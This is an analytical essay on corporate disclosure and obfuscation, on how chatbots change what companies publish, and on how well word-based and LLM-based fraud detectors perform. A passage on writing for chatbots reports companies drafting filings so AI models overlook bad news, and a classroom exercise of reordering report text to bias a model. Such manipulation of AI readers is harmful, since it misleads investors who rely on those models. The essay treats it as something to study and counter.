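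Their explanation begins with the errors early chatbots made. They asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, 100 times for each of 100 companies' 2020 earnings forecasts. The model wrongly answered that there was no forecast 23 percent of the time when a company had issued one, and it made up a forecast 62 percent of the time when the company had not.

Such inventions make silence less suspicious. Take Smith's students again, whose GPAs are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and suppose that they are applying for jobs. An employer who reads an application notices a missing grade and assumes that it is low. An employer who relies on a chatbot receives the true grade if the student gave one, and otherwise an invented grade, drawn at random from the same range. The employer knows that this happens but can't tell which grades are real. From the formula that Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues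 derive for this case, the outcome with chatbots is as follows:

| Share of employers who rely on the chatbot | Students stay silent below | Share of students who stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0% |
| One in ten | 2.17 | 8% |
| Half | 2.59 | 29% |
| All | 3.00 | 50% |

Students with bad grades can now hide behind the grades the chatbot makes up, some of which are flattering. So they no longer need ungraded classmates to hide among, as they did in Dye's model. Employers also start to discount every grade the chatbot gives them, including the true ones, so students gain less by revealing a good grade.

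To test the prediction on real companies, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied 1,252 US companies from 2021 to 2023, comparing those followed by at least one analyst with technical training, such as an engineering degree, with those followed by none. After ChatGPT's launch, companies with a technically trained analyst became less likely than the others to issue a forecast in a given quarter. The gap was 20 percent of the average rate for forecasts of all kinds and 37 percent of the average rate for forecasts of earnings per share. The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch, and the gap appeared about one quarter after it and then grew. It was larger for companies with foreign operations, which are more complicated and which an AI model is presumably more likely to get wrong.

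The paper's measure of who used AI is weak. In a 2024 survey it cites, 46 percent of workers with technical degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 40 percent of those with degrees in business, economics or communication. Six percentage points seems too small a difference to explain a fall of 20 to 37 percent in forecasts. Companies that attract technically trained analysts are probably also in different industries from other companies, and 2023 may have been harder to forecast in some industries than in others. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other explanations.

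The theory isn't settled either. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu show in *Disclosure under noisy information processing* that companies may disclose everything when investors learn of reports through unreliable intermediaries and disclosure costs the companies little. The mechanism should also matter less as models improve. GPT-3.5 answered these questions from memory, whereas a current model can search for the forecast and answer that there isn't one.

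The study is still a useful warning that a new reader can affect what companies publish as well as how they word it. Prices seemed to absorb news faster at the companies with technically trained analysts, but Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found no significant increase in the total information in prices. They suggest that the effects of faster reading and fewer forecasts may have cancelled each other out.

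### When AI writes the text

Companies now use the same kind of software to write. In *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, Irons ran company disclosures through two commercial AI detectors and found significantly more AI-like text after the release of GPT-4 in early 2023. An AI assistant would seem ideal for a manager with something to hide, since it can rephrase a paragraph in any tone and find harmless synonyms with little effort.

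The main evidence so far on earnings calls comes from *More Than Human*, a study of calls from 2015 to 2024. It found no sign that AI-generated language helped managers to mislead investors, although that language was more positive and more sophisticated than the rest. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used less of it. Calls with more AI-generated text were associated with larger share price responses to earnings, narrower bid-ask spreads and smaller errors in analysts' forecasts. These benefits were greatest where the chief executive's own style was unclear or inconsistent in tone, so the software may mostly have helped poor communicators.

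The study's findings call for caution, partly because it had to infer which passages AI had written. Its period begins seven years before ChatGPT, when very few companies can have been using AI to draft their calls, so much of what a detector picks up in those early years is likely to be polished human prose. A manager with a secret may also prefer to choose every word himself, in which case we can't judge his honesty from his avoidance of AI.

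*Will AI make corporate communication sound the same?* (Ammann, 2026) describes research by Jujun Huang of Binghamton University and her colleagues on a large sample of earnings calls. The prepared presentations had become very similar across companies, while the live answers to analysts remained distinct. Share prices tended to react more negatively at first when the language was more similar. Huang attributes this to investors assuming that standardised language contains little news about the particular company.

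These results are compatible because *More Than Human* measured how strongly prices responded to earnings, while Huang's group measured whether the response was good or bad. A clear text can produce a strong response to the figures even if investors mark the company down slightly for sounding like everyone else. But similar language may also make companies harder to tell apart. If AI gives every presentation the same even tone, readers can no longer notice when Aldine sounds unusually nervous, even though nobody at Aldine meant to remove that clue.

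The same could happen in filings. Esade's *When AI writes risk* warns investors not to mistake smoother language for better disclosure, and suggests asking whether a company's risks changed more than its description of them did. This is a sensible test, because if the text stays the same while the business changes, every sentence can be true and readers can still miss the change.

*The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the accounting professor Keren Bar-Hava, makes a much stronger claim. She had ChatGPT and Gemini score 80 MD&As from 20 large US companies on how much they seemed written for machines and on signs of manipulated tone, such as upbeat language beside poor results. The scores for machine orientation rose steadily from 2021 to 2024, when more than 60 percent of the companies scored high on both measures.

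I would not put much weight on this. The sample is small, at twenty companies, and there is no comparison group of companies with few machine readers. The first score is also higher for structured formatting and consistent language, which a company might adopt for its human readers. Bar-Hava treats agreement between the two chatbots as confirmation of the scores and disagreement as a useful warning, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against the scores.

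### Writing for chatbots in 2026

Companies now have good reason to think about AI readers. The press release service TMX Newsfile reports that OpenAI and Microsoft accounted for more than half of the AI activity on its releases in 2025. Aldine's managers know that an investor who asks a chatbot about the company may never open its 10-K.

Most public advice to companies is about making their reports easy for machines to read. Romanek, writing for the law firm Cooley in *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters*, recommends clean formatting, consistent labels on figures and links between related sections. He also tells companies to keep their calls "human and honest", because investors use AI to look for evasiveness. Q4, a company that builds investor websites, sells a service meant to make its clients' pages appear in AI answers. The stock exchange operator Euronext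 also advises companies on influencing chatbots' answers about them, and warns that planting misleading information for this purpose would raise problems under the EU's market abuse rules.

Morgan-Harrold, of the British reporting consultancy Jones and Palmer, says the firm tests clients' annual reports on current language models during production. The improvements he lists include clearer structure and the "deliberate handling of silence on sensitive topics". That could mean telling readers plainly why the company is not commenting on something, which would help them. But a company that can test each draft on a model can also keep editing until the model's output no longer mentions bad news such as a lost customer.

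Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies already draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down information that executives don't want to highlight. This would be full obfuscation aimed at a machine. But the article names no company that has done it, quotes no filing and doesn't estimate how many companies do it.

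The article supports this with a classroom exercise. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, asks his students to get a more favourable response from a language model only by rearranging the text of a company's report, for instance by moving a later section to the front. The article says that some models then give less weight to what ends up in the middle of the document.

The exercise shows that the trick can work on some models. It would be hard to prosecute, because every sentence is true and remains in the report. Real companies have less freedom than the students, since the items in a 10-K normally come in a set order, but they can still rearrange paragraphs within the MD&A. Levy also has other students take the investor's side and try to undo the bias their classmates introduced.

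## How well models detect deceptive company text

For well over a decade, researchers have tried to detect false company accounts from the language managers use when writing or answering questions about them. Their detectors do better than chance, but known fraud is so rare that nearly all the companies the detectors flag have no known fraud. In 2025, researchers tested large language models on Japanese annual reports, and the best one did slightly worse than a simple program that used only the figures.

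Fraud is different from obfuscation. Aldine's report is hard to read but true, so even a perfect fraud detector would not flag it. Researchers study fraud partly because the SEC publishes its cases against companies with false accounts, which lets them check their answers. Nobody keeps a similar list of companies that buried true facts deep in their reports.

### Building a detector

A text-based detector takes four steps to build:

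1. Collect old reports or transcripts and label those that later turned out to be false.
2. Turn each text into numbers, called features, such as how often each word occurs.
3. Train a program to find the combination of features that best separates the labelled frauds from the rest.
4. Try the program on texts that it did not see in training, preferably from later years. This is an out-of-sample test. With enough features, a program can fit its training cases almost perfectly by coincidence, so its score on those cases means little.

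The labels usually come from SEC enforcement cases or from restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published. Dechow and colleagues (2011) point out that many restatements correct honest mistakes. They used SEC cases, though the companies in those cases typically neither admit nor deny guilt. Shareholder lawsuits are another possible source, but they mostly involve companies whose share price fell a long way.

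Researchers usually report a detector's performance as its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fraudulent text a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Accuracy, the share of texts classified correctly, is a poor measure because a program that labels every text honest would be right about 98 or 99 percent of the time.

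### Executives discussing false accounts

Larcker and Zakolyukina looked for deception in what executives said on earnings calls (*Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, 2012). From 29,663 transcripts dated September 2003 to May 2007, they extracted about 17,000 cases of a chief executive speaking and 16,000 of a chief financial officer. If a company later restated its accounts for the quarter a call covered, they assumed that its executives had known the truth during the call.

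They tried four definitions of a deceptive call. The loosest required a restatement and another sign of trouble, such as a change of auditor, and covered about 14 percent of the calls. The strictest required an SEC case and covered less than 2 percent. Their program counted words in categories such as negations, anxiety words and references to shareholder value, ignoring word order.

The AUC rose from 0.57 with the loosest definition to 0.63 with the strictest for chief executives, and from 0.58 to 0.67 for chief financial officers. At best, the program ranked a deceptive call above an honest one about two times in three. Shares of the companies whose chief financial officers scored as most deceptive later underperformed by 4 to 11 percent a year, but chief executives' scores did not reliably predict returns.

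Larcker and Zakolyukina divided the calls into ten random groups, trained the program on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. This test was easier than it looks because a company that restated a whole year could contribute four deceptive calls by the same person, some of which would land in the training groups and some in the test group. The program could therefore do well by learning how particular executives talk, and it would probably have done worse on new executives in later years.

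### Words and topics in annual reports

Larcker and Zakolyukina chose their word categories in advance, mostly from psychology. Purda and Skillicorn (2015), in *Accounting Variables, Deception, and a Bag of Words*, instead ranked the words in MD&As by how well each one separated fraudulent reports from truthful ones. An algorithm then used the top 200 words to give each report a "probability of truth". These words included "acquisition", "settlement", "debt" and "lease".

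The method spotted 80 percent of frauds, according to *Sniffing Out Fraud, Word by Word*, from Queen's School of Business. An earlier paper, *Detecting Fraud in Financial Reports* (Skillicorn and Purda, 2012), gives an accuracy of up to 88 percent per report. The 80 percent figure doesn't show that the method is better than one with an AUC of 0.67, because a detector can catch 80 percent of frauds by flagging 80 percent of all reports at random. Judging how useful the detector is also requires the rate of false alarms. The school describes the sample as reports from companies that the SEC had taken action against, so fraud must have been far more common in it than among ordinary filings.

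A more persuasive result is that a company's probability of truth dropped sharply between its last honest quarter and its first fraudulent one. Differences between industries can't explain that drop, because each company is compared with itself. But a company's word choices may partly reflect events there. A business that has just bought a competitor will write "acquisition" more often, and may also have more opportunities to misstate its accounts.

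Hoberg and Lewis (2017) looked for unusual content instead of suspicious words. They compared the MD&As of fraudulent companies with those of companies of similar industry, size and age, and with the same companies' MD&As from honest years, and found the fraudulent ones abnormal in both comparisons (described in Amin and Aßenmacher, 2025, *Do Companies Reveal Their Own Fraud?*). According to a CFA Institute digest (2017) of the study, which used reports for 1997 to 2010, fraudulent companies wrote too little about liquidity (whether they had enough cash) and too much about revenue growth, and their managers referred to themselves less when explaining results.

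Hoberg and Lewis found no link between complex text and fraud, which suggests that a Fog score may not help detect it. One possible reason is that a company that has invented a profit has no loss to obscure. But Lo and colleagues found more complex MD&As at companies that had probably nudged their profits upwards, so outright fraud may affect the text differently from bending the accounting rules.

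Brown, Crowley and Elliott (2020) used the topics discussed in company reports to predict intentional misreporting. A program identifies each topic as a group of words that tend to occur together, such as "loan", "interest" and "maturity", and then calculates how much of each report belongs to each topic. This can detect an omission, because a company that avoids discussing its debts will have an unusually low share of that topic.

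Amin and Aßenmacher tested topics and several other methods under harder conditions. They trained programs on MD&As filed up to 2008 and tested them on 2,408 from 2011, 64 of which were fraudulent. They left the gap because the SEC typically takes about three years after a fraud ends to expose it, so a detector built in 2011 could not have learned from recent cases.

The best text-based program in the study used 29 topics and had an AUC of 0.68. With 100 topics the AUC was 0.59 to 0.62, and with word counts it was barely above chance. Programs that used only tabular data about the filings reached 0.71 to 0.72. One type of program, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified 97 percent of the reports correctly whichever text features it used. But 97 percent of the reports in the test were honest, and when the program used topics, it caught practically none of the 64 frauds.

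### Signs of deception that recur

Two studies found that deceptive company text showed signs of overselling and left out trouble. Larcker and Zakolyukina found that deceptive chief executives used more extremely positive words and fewer anxiety words, although psychologists' work on lying had suggested they would use more anxiety words. Hoberg and Lewis found that fraudulent companies emphasized growing revenue in their MD&As and wrote too little about liquidity.

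Stylistic signs of deception have been less consistent across settings and speakers. Hoberg and Lewis found fewer self-references in fraudulent reports, but on calls Larcker and Zakolyukina found no reliable difference in how often deceptive and truthful chief executives said "I". Deceptive chief financial officers said it less often, but only when deception was defined most loosely. They also spoke for longer and used more negations, while deceptive chief executives did neither.

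Phrases such as "you know" and "everybody knows" were the strongest sign of deception that the two kinds of executive had in common. The odds of deception roughly doubled when these phrases made up an extra 1 percent of an executive's words. For a chief executive, that would mean adding 29 such words to the six or so used in a typical call. Differences that large are rare, so the phrases are of little help in judging most calls.

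Overselling and omission are therefore better supported as signs of fraud than any habit of style, though the evidence comes from only a few studies. They are also harder for software to detect. A program can count how often an executive says "you know" from the text alone, but to detect that a company has said too little about its cash, it needs an estimate of what a similar company would have said.

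### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a regulator has 10,000 reports, 100 of them fraudulent, and a detector that flags 70 percent of fraudulent reports and 20 percent of honest ones. The detector will flag 70 fraudulent reports and 1,980 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 3.4 percent of its 2,050 flags will be correct.

In general,

share of flags that are right = b × s / [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

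where b is the share of all reports that are fraudulent (the base rate), s is the share of frauds the detector catches and f is the share of honest reports it flags by mistake. When b is small, reducing f helps far more than increasing s.

| Frauds caught | Honest companies cleared | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 70 | 1,980 | 3.4% |
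| 100% | 80% | 100 | 1,980 | 4.8% |
| 70% | 98% | 70 | 198 | 26% |
| 70% | 99.9% | 70 | about 10 | 88% |

The detector in the first row would have an AUC of at least about 0.75, which is better than the text-based detectors described so far. Larcker and Zakolyukina's results show the same problem with real calls. When they flagged roughly the most suspicious tenth of chief financial officers' calls, they caught 27 percent of the calls that led to SEC cases, but only 4.7 percent of the flags were right, compared with 3.9 percent for chief executives.

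In the example, a flagged company is about nine times as likely to be fraudulent as one that the detector clears, so a flag could help a regulator decide which reports to read first. It would not justify an accusation, because a regulator who investigated 100 flagged companies picked at random would expect to find only three or four frauds.

The base rate also explains why a detector can perform very well in a research paper but poorly in use. Many researchers test on samples in which about half the reports are fraudulent, because otherwise they would have too few frauds to study. In such a sample, almost four out of five flags from the detector in the example would be correct.

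### Frauds that nobody caught

The SEC can only bring cases over frauds it knows about. Researchers label reports that didn't lead to a case as honest, including those of companies that got away with fraud. They therefore train the detector on some successful deceptions as examples of honest writing, and if it flags one during testing, they count this as a mistake.

If the regulator's 10,000 reports contain another 100 undiscovered frauds, and the detector catches 70 percent of these too, then about 6.7 percent of its flags are right, twice the measured figure. But the undiscovered frauds may have had more skilful writers, in which case the detector would catch fewer of them. Nobody can tell from SEC cases alone, because they include only frauds that were discovered.

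Recent reports are especially likely to have wrong labels. Amin and Aßenmacher found that frauds went undetected for an average of 6.5 years. A similar delay may partly explain why the share of calls labeled deceptive in Larcker and Zakolyukina's sample fell from about 20 percent in 2003 and 2004 to 4 percent in 2007, since later problems had had less time to come to light.

Long frauds also cause a testing problem called leakage. The average fraud in Amin and Aßenmacher's data lasted about three years. If a company lied from 2005 to 2008 and a researcher trains a detector on reports up to 2006, the training data includes two of the company's reports labelled "fraud". Much of an annual report barely changes from year to year, so when the researcher tests the detector on 2007 reports, the detector may recognise the company without having learned anything about deception.

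Bao and colleagues published a model in 2020 that used figures from financial statements instead of text, and it became the subject of a dispute about leakage. A critic argued that parts of some long frauds had remained in both the training and the test years, which would make the model look better at finding new frauds than it was. Researchers can avoid this by keeping all of a company's reports in either the training set or the test set, but if they also want to test on later years, they lose some of their already scarce frauds.

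### Reading words in context

The older detectors may have had weak results because they counted words without considering context. In *Is Positive Sentiment in Corporate Annual Reports Informative?*, Azimi and Agrawal (2021) give an example of bad news that contains many positive words. A 10-K warns that competitors may achieve greater acceptance, which would limit the company's ability to gain customer loyalty.

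Azimi and Agrawal labelled 8,000 sentences from 10-Ks by hand as positive, negative or neutral. Loughran and McDonald's word lists classified 45 percent of them correctly. A statistical method that learns from labelled sentences but ignores word order got about 78 percent right. A neural network that processes the words in sequence got about 90 percent right, and did equally well on 1,500 sentences that were not in its training data.

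Crowley and Wong (2021), in *Understanding Sentiment Through Context*, found a similar problem in whole reports. They broke 35,362 MD&As into short statements, such as "company's earnings increased by 5%", and used a program to sort these into 131 groups by meaning. After reading samples, they expected 31 groups to be negative, but only 14 of those were associated with a higher count of negative words.

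Crowley and Wong then tried to predict which companies would later disclose a material weakness, meaning a serious gap in their controls over the accounts. More negative wording predicted more material weaknesses when it appeared in 12 of the 131 groups, but fewer when it appeared in 7 others. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and with so many groups, some of these associations may be due to chance. Still, negative wording could be a good sign, because a company that writes about its past errors may be correcting them.

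Models that read tone better are not yet much better at detecting fraud. Amin and Aßenmacher also tried ModernBERT, a recent language model that takes context into account, and got an AUC of 0.61 to 0.62. This was lower than they got with 29 topics, which ignore word order. But they used ModernBERT only to turn each report into features for another program, so they did not test what a model can work out by reasoning about a report.

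### Large language models as fraud detectors

In *EDINET-Bench*, Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge from Japanese annual reports whether each company was committing fraud. To find fraudulent reports, they had a model read the reasons for amendment given in 6,712 reports, then checked by hand the 668 it classed as fraudulent. The test set had 224 reports, 122 of them fraudulent, and shared no companies with the training set.

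The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an AUC of 0.73 with both the text and the figures. GPT-5 scored 0.67. A conventional program trained on a summary of each company's figures scored 0.75. The text helped most of the language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 0.63 with the figures alone. But some of the improvement came from doubtful reasoning, since models sometimes treated a well-known auditor as a sign of honesty.

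Sugiura and colleagues gave each model one report and a short prompt. A human investigator would also look at competitors' reports, news and the company's internal records, so a model with access to these might do better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read each report in about 10 seconds for about 10 cents, so the main expense would be investigating the false alarms.

Larcker and Zakolyukina also compared text with financial figures, and in both studies the best detector of serious fraud used figures alone.

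| Study | How the test was separated from the training data | AUC with text | AUC with figures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larcker and Zakolyukina (chief financial officers, SEC cases) | Random groups of calls | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Sugiura and colleagues | Different companies | 0.73 (text and figures) | 0.75 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the companies, texts and labels differ. Larcker and Zakolyukina also found that language-based models did as well as accounting models, and often better, under their looser definitions of deception. But the table provides no evidence that fraudulent companies reveal more in their words than in their numbers.

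*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that is closer to the problem of misleading but plausible text. It contains 294 passages from the filings of companies that the SEC had taken action against. Each passage misled readers through what it emphasised or left out, even if no sentence was false on its own. For example, a company might credit its growth to customer demand without mentioning that it had recorded sales too early.

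GPT-5.5 labeled only 4.1 percent of these passages misleading. A much smaller Qwen model that reasons before answering did best, at 24.5 percent. All the passages were misleading, so the test cannot measure false alarms, and a model that labeled everything misleading would have scored 100 percent. The Qwen model may have done better only because it labels text misleading more often, whether or not it is.

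In a separate task with 34 cases, the models also received the original and corrected figures. Every model then called at least 97 percent of the companies' explanations misleading. The models may have been reacting to the presence of a correction, which is a strong hint. But the contrast also suggests that the low scores on text alone were partly due to a lack of information in the text. If a company writes that strong demand increased its sales, nobody can tell from that sentence whether the sales were real.

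Stronger models released since these tests may do better. But researchers need to check whether any language model is detecting a fraud or remembering it from training. A model given Enron's annual report for 2000 was probably trained on hundreds of accounts of the company's collapse. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found that models often recall what happened to particular companies in years covered by their training data, and decline to answer about years outside it.

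Researchers can remove names and figures from the text, but this also removes evidence. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives the example of a layoff announcement that becomes "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", so the reader can no longer tell whether the company is in trouble or merely trimming a department.

Sugiura and colleagues checked in two ways whether the models were relying on memory. First, they gave several models the companies' financial tables and asked for the companies' names, and no model got more than 5 percent right. This check is incomplete because the models did best in the main test when they also had the text, which may make a company much easier to recognise. Second, they found that results were no worse for recent years, which a model is less likely to have read about. This is better evidence against memory, but only a test on reports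 published after a model's training would settle the question.

Liu and colleagues did not report a similar check. Remembering the scandals would normally raise a model's score, but GPT-5.5 missed about 96 percent of the misleading passages, so any such memory did not help it much.

### When managers know about the detector

No published study appears to have measured how accurate a fraud detector remains after the people it is meant to catch learn how it works. The managers in all the studies above had little reason to write with the detector in mind. Some companies began to avoid Loughran and McDonald's negative words, but those words measure tone, and nobody has tested whether avoiding them helped conceal fraud.

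In response to the objection that managers could avoid the suspicious words, Purda argued that her method also depends on combinations and frequencies of words, and that its users can keep updating it. Combinations are harder to avoid than single words if managers have to guess which ones the detector uses. But a manager with a copy of the detector could revise a draft until its score improved, without understanding why.

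Detectors are also slow to update, while a manager can test a new draft in minutes. Developers can train a detector on a fraud only after someone has exposed it, which in Amin and Aßenmacher's data happened an average of 6.5 years after the fraud began. If managers changed their style in 2027, the first large set of labelled examples might not arrive until the early 2030s.

Larcker and Zakolyukina's program did about as well on the prepared part of the calls as on the answers to analysts, which is a little indirect evidence that ordinary preparation did not remove all the signs of deception. Investor relations consultants told them that executives sometimes rehearse their answers extensively, and they warned that heavy rehearsal would make deception very hard to detect. Those executives were preparing for human listeners, though, and had no detector to practise against.

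An experiment could measure the effect of practice directly. Researchers could ask experienced managers to write reports about false accounts, let half of them use the detector while they revise, and compare how many reports it catches in each group. People would also need to read the revised reports, since a draft that evades the detector might look more suspicious to an analyst.

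## Which countermeasures worked in corporate reporting

Methods for catching obfuscation tend to look best when they are new, because managers have not yet prepared for them. A fairer test is whether a method still works after managers and their lawyers have had time to adapt, but researchers have measured this for few methods. The SEC's plain English rule, which has the longest record, improved the style of prospectuses for about two years before the effect began to fade.

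### What the plain English rule changed

The SEC's *Plain English Disclosure*, which took effect on 1 October 1998, required companies to write the cover pages, summary and risk factors of a prospectus in short sentences and everyday words, and to put complicated material in tables or bullet lists where possible. A looser standard for the rest of the prospectus discouraged needless repetition and vague boilerplate, stock wording that could describe almost any company. In 2005 the SEC extended the rule to regular reports, according to IR Impact's *Are issuers heeding SEC guidelines on clear writing?* (2016). It now covers the risk factors in Aldine's 10-K, but not the MD&A, where Aldine explains its loss.

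The SEC had also considered making companies limit the number of risk factors and list them in order of importance, but it dropped both ideas after receiving comments. Companies could therefore comply and still easily hide an important risk in a long list. Aldine, for example, could describe the possible loss of its largest customer in plain English but list it 31st out of 40 risks.

*Regulating Substance Through Form* (McClane, 2018) studied 2,255 prospectuses for initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies sell shares to the public for the first time. A program gave each prospectus a single score by counting how often it followed or broke the SEC's advice on matters such as sentence length, passive verbs and superfluous words. Scores were fairly stable until the SEC announced its plain English rule in January 1998. They then rose steeply, peaked in mid-2000 and drifted down. Scores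 for the management's discussion and analysis (MD&A) ended well below where they had started, and only the section on how the company would spend the money kept its gains.

The score adds all its measures together, so it doesn't show whether companies changed their sentence length more than their choice of words. It also leaves out document length. The average prospectus grew from just under 40,000 words in 1996 to just over 100,000 in 2010, so investors had far more to read even when the sentences were shorter.

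The rule influenced text it did not cover. McClane found improvements throughout the prospectus, and 10-Ks changed too. But Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Regulation and financial disclosure*, found that companies were more likely to improve a 10-K when they were about to issue shares, which is when they most want investors to understand them. A company that had lost a customer and had no plans to raise money had less reason to make its 10-K clearer.

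The reason compliance faded is unclear. Following the rule did not raise legal fees or delay the sale of shares, so companies saved little by ignoring it. The usual penalty was also light, a comment letter from SEC staff. McClane suggests that standards may have slipped once the SEC and the lawyers turned their attention elsewhere. In the MD&A, new requirements for technical disclosure may also have lowered the scores.

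Other documents followed a similar course. *Determinants and Consequences of Earnings Disclosure Readability* (Meckfessel, 2012) found that quarterly earnings releases became harder to read between 1997 and 2007, and that the SEC's guidelines halted the decline only temporarily. Companies did not have to follow the rule in those releases, so the result shows the effect of encouragement rather than of a legal requirement. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that 10-Ks became longer, more repetitive and less specific from 1996 to 2013. Mutual funds do have to use plain English, but the short prospectuses they filed between 2010 and 2020 often failed to meet the standard, according to *Promise & Peril of Plain English* (Tucker and Xia, 2023).

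### An attack on boilerplate that backfired

McClane also measured copying by comparing the wording of each prospectus with that of others from the same industry in the preceding year. Copying had been increasing before the rule took effect. It then fell until 2003 and rose again in every section he examined except the description of the business.

In 2003 the SEC issued guidance against cut-and-paste language in the MD&A. McClane compared copying in the MD&A with copying in the sections that the guidance did not mention. Relative to those sections, copying in the MD&A rose, contrary to the guidance's aim, when he followed the successive deals of each investment bank or of each bank's law firm. He found no effect when he followed the law firms that worked for the companies themselves.

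McClane argues that lawyers learned from the guidance where the SEC would be looking. A cautious lawyer who expects scrutiny will prefer a paragraph that SEC staff have already accepted from another company to a new one. He also allows that some companies may have had strategic reasons to be vague in a section about to get more attention. Either way, closer monitoring seems to have made the wording safer rather than more informative. The comparison supports this only if the MD&A would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other sections, which is uncertain because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was changing disclosure at the same time.

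### Whether readers learned more

A style rule is useful only if it helps readers learn more. McClane looked for signs of this in how far share prices jumped on the first day of trading. Banks deliberately price new shares somewhat below what investors will pay, but a very large jump suggests that investors were unsure what the company was worth. Companies whose prospectuses contained more boilerplate had larger jumps, and those with more boilerplate in some sections were also more likely to be sued. Plain English scores had no reliable link to the size of the jump or the likelihood of a lawsuit.

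This suggests that specific facts matter more to investors than short sentences do. McClane points out that a lawyer replacing a copied warning with a specific one may first have to find out how likely the risk is and what the company has done about it. Shortening a sentence doesn't require this work. But weaker companies may also copy more warnings, and McClane's controls for age, size and financial backing can't rule that out.

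*The Plain English Mandate and Ex Ante Uncertainty* (Thai, Clarkson and Herbohn, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion from 1,377 IPOs between 2002 and 2019. It scored each prospectus for conciseness, specific detail, uncertain wording, repetition and bullet lists. Companies that complied more closely with the plain English mandate had less volatile share prices in the 60 days after the IPO, except at very high levels of compliance. Bullet lists were associated with more volatility, although the SEC recommends them.

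Thai and colleagues also found that three of their five measures (specific words, uncertain words and bullet points) seemed to capture a single quality, which they interpret as the company's riskiness. A stable share price may therefore reflect a safe business as much as a clear prospectus. All the filings date from after 1998, so the study can't show what the rule changed.

Some evidence suggests that clearer reports reach more people. *Measuring Readability in Financial Text* (Tinbergen Institute, 2010), Tim Loughran's summary of a talk, reports that small investors traded more in companies whose 10-Ks were closer to plain English. But more trading doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, and small investors in Rennekamp's experiment reacted more strongly to readable news, whether it was good or bad.

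The effect on judgement looks even less predictable in a later experiment. In *The Inconsistent Effects of Plain English Disclosures on Nonprofessional Investors' Risk Judgments* (2018), 359 small investors read about business risks in either plain English or legalese. They rated competition as a greater risk when it was described in plain English, but a weakness in the company's internal controls as a greater risk when it was described in legalese. For information security, the style made no difference. The risks had no correct rating, so we can't tell which readers judged better. But a company that had to disclose weak controls might worry investors less by following the SEC's advice to use plain English.

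### Comparing a report with last year's

Unlike style rules, comparing two reports doesn't require the writer's cooperation. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with those the same companies had filed a year earlier. Companies normally reuse most of last year's text, so a manager who rewrites a section may have a reason.

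The paper uses four measures of similarity. Suppose Aldine wrote last year, "Our largest customer renewed its contract in June," and this year changes "renewed" to "cancelled". The two sentences share seven of their eight words.

- Cosine similarity compares how often each word occurs. With a and b for a word's counts in the two texts, it is Σab / (√Σa² × √Σb²), which here is 7 / (√8 × √8) = 0.875.
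- Jaccard similarity is the number of different words that both texts contain, divided by the number that appear in either. Here it is 7/9, or 0.78.
- Minimum edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one text into the other. Here it is one.
- A side-by-side comparison counts additions, deletions and changes, much as a word processor does when it tracks changes.

The sentence has hardly changed by any of these measures, although its meaning has reversed. The method relies on companies usually adding more new text than this when they have bad news.

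Comparing a company's successive reports worked surprisingly well. In the most profitable version of the strategy, investors who bought shares in the companies that changed their reports least, and bet against those that changed them most, would have earned 1.88 percentage points a month after adjusting for common risks. Large changes also predicted bankruptcies and lower earnings. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, which suggests that most investors had not compared them with earlier ones.

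The data in *Lazy Prices* end in 2014, before the paper had made its method well known, so they can't show whether the method kept working. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 published predictors of share returns and found that the returns from trading on them were 58 percent lower after publication. Profits from the *Lazy Prices* method could fall in the same way without companies having learned to evade it. If investors all compared the reports on the day of filing, prices would adjust at once and the profits would disappear, even though the method still detected bad news. To find out whether companies have adapted, researchers would have to check whether large changes in the text still predict poor earnings.

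A company that wanted to defeat the comparison could keep the old text and slip in small edits, like Aldine's one word, or rewrite the whole report every year so that important changes no longer stand out. Rewriting everything takes little work now that AI can do it. *Uncovering Information* (Costello, Levy and Nikolaev, 2023) describes further limits that apply even if nobody is trying to hide anything. Deleting an irrelevant paragraph lowers the similarity score just as adding an important one does. The new text may also repeat news that the company announced months earlier. And a low score shows that something has changed, but not what.

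McClane measured copying between prospectuses with cosine similarity and interpreted an average score of 0.37 as meaning that 37 percent of their text was identical. This is too literal, because two documents can share many words without sharing a sentence. His figures are better for following trends than for estimating how much lawyers copied.

### Questions managers did not write

Milgrom's salesman chooses which facts his buyer hears, but on an earnings call analysts can ask for specific facts. If an analyst asks how much of next year's revenue depended on the customer that left, and Aldine responds by describing its valves, the analyst will notice that it hasn't answered the question.

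*Non-Answers during Conference Calls* (Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2021) measured how often managers decline to answer questions. It used a set of phrases to identify replies in which a manager refused to give the information, could not give it or promised it after the call. "We don't break out revenue by customer" would count as a refusal. About 11 percent of questions got a non-answer, and the rate was stable over time and similar across industries.

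Managers can have reasons other than bad news for not answering a question. They were more willing to answer before raising capital, just as they were more likely to write clear 10-Ks before issuing shares. They gave more non-answers where competition was intense, especially to questions about products, which fits Verrecchia's explanation that companies stay silent to avoid informing competitors. An analyst who took every non-answer as a sign of bad news would therefore wrongly suspect many companies that were only protecting their plans.

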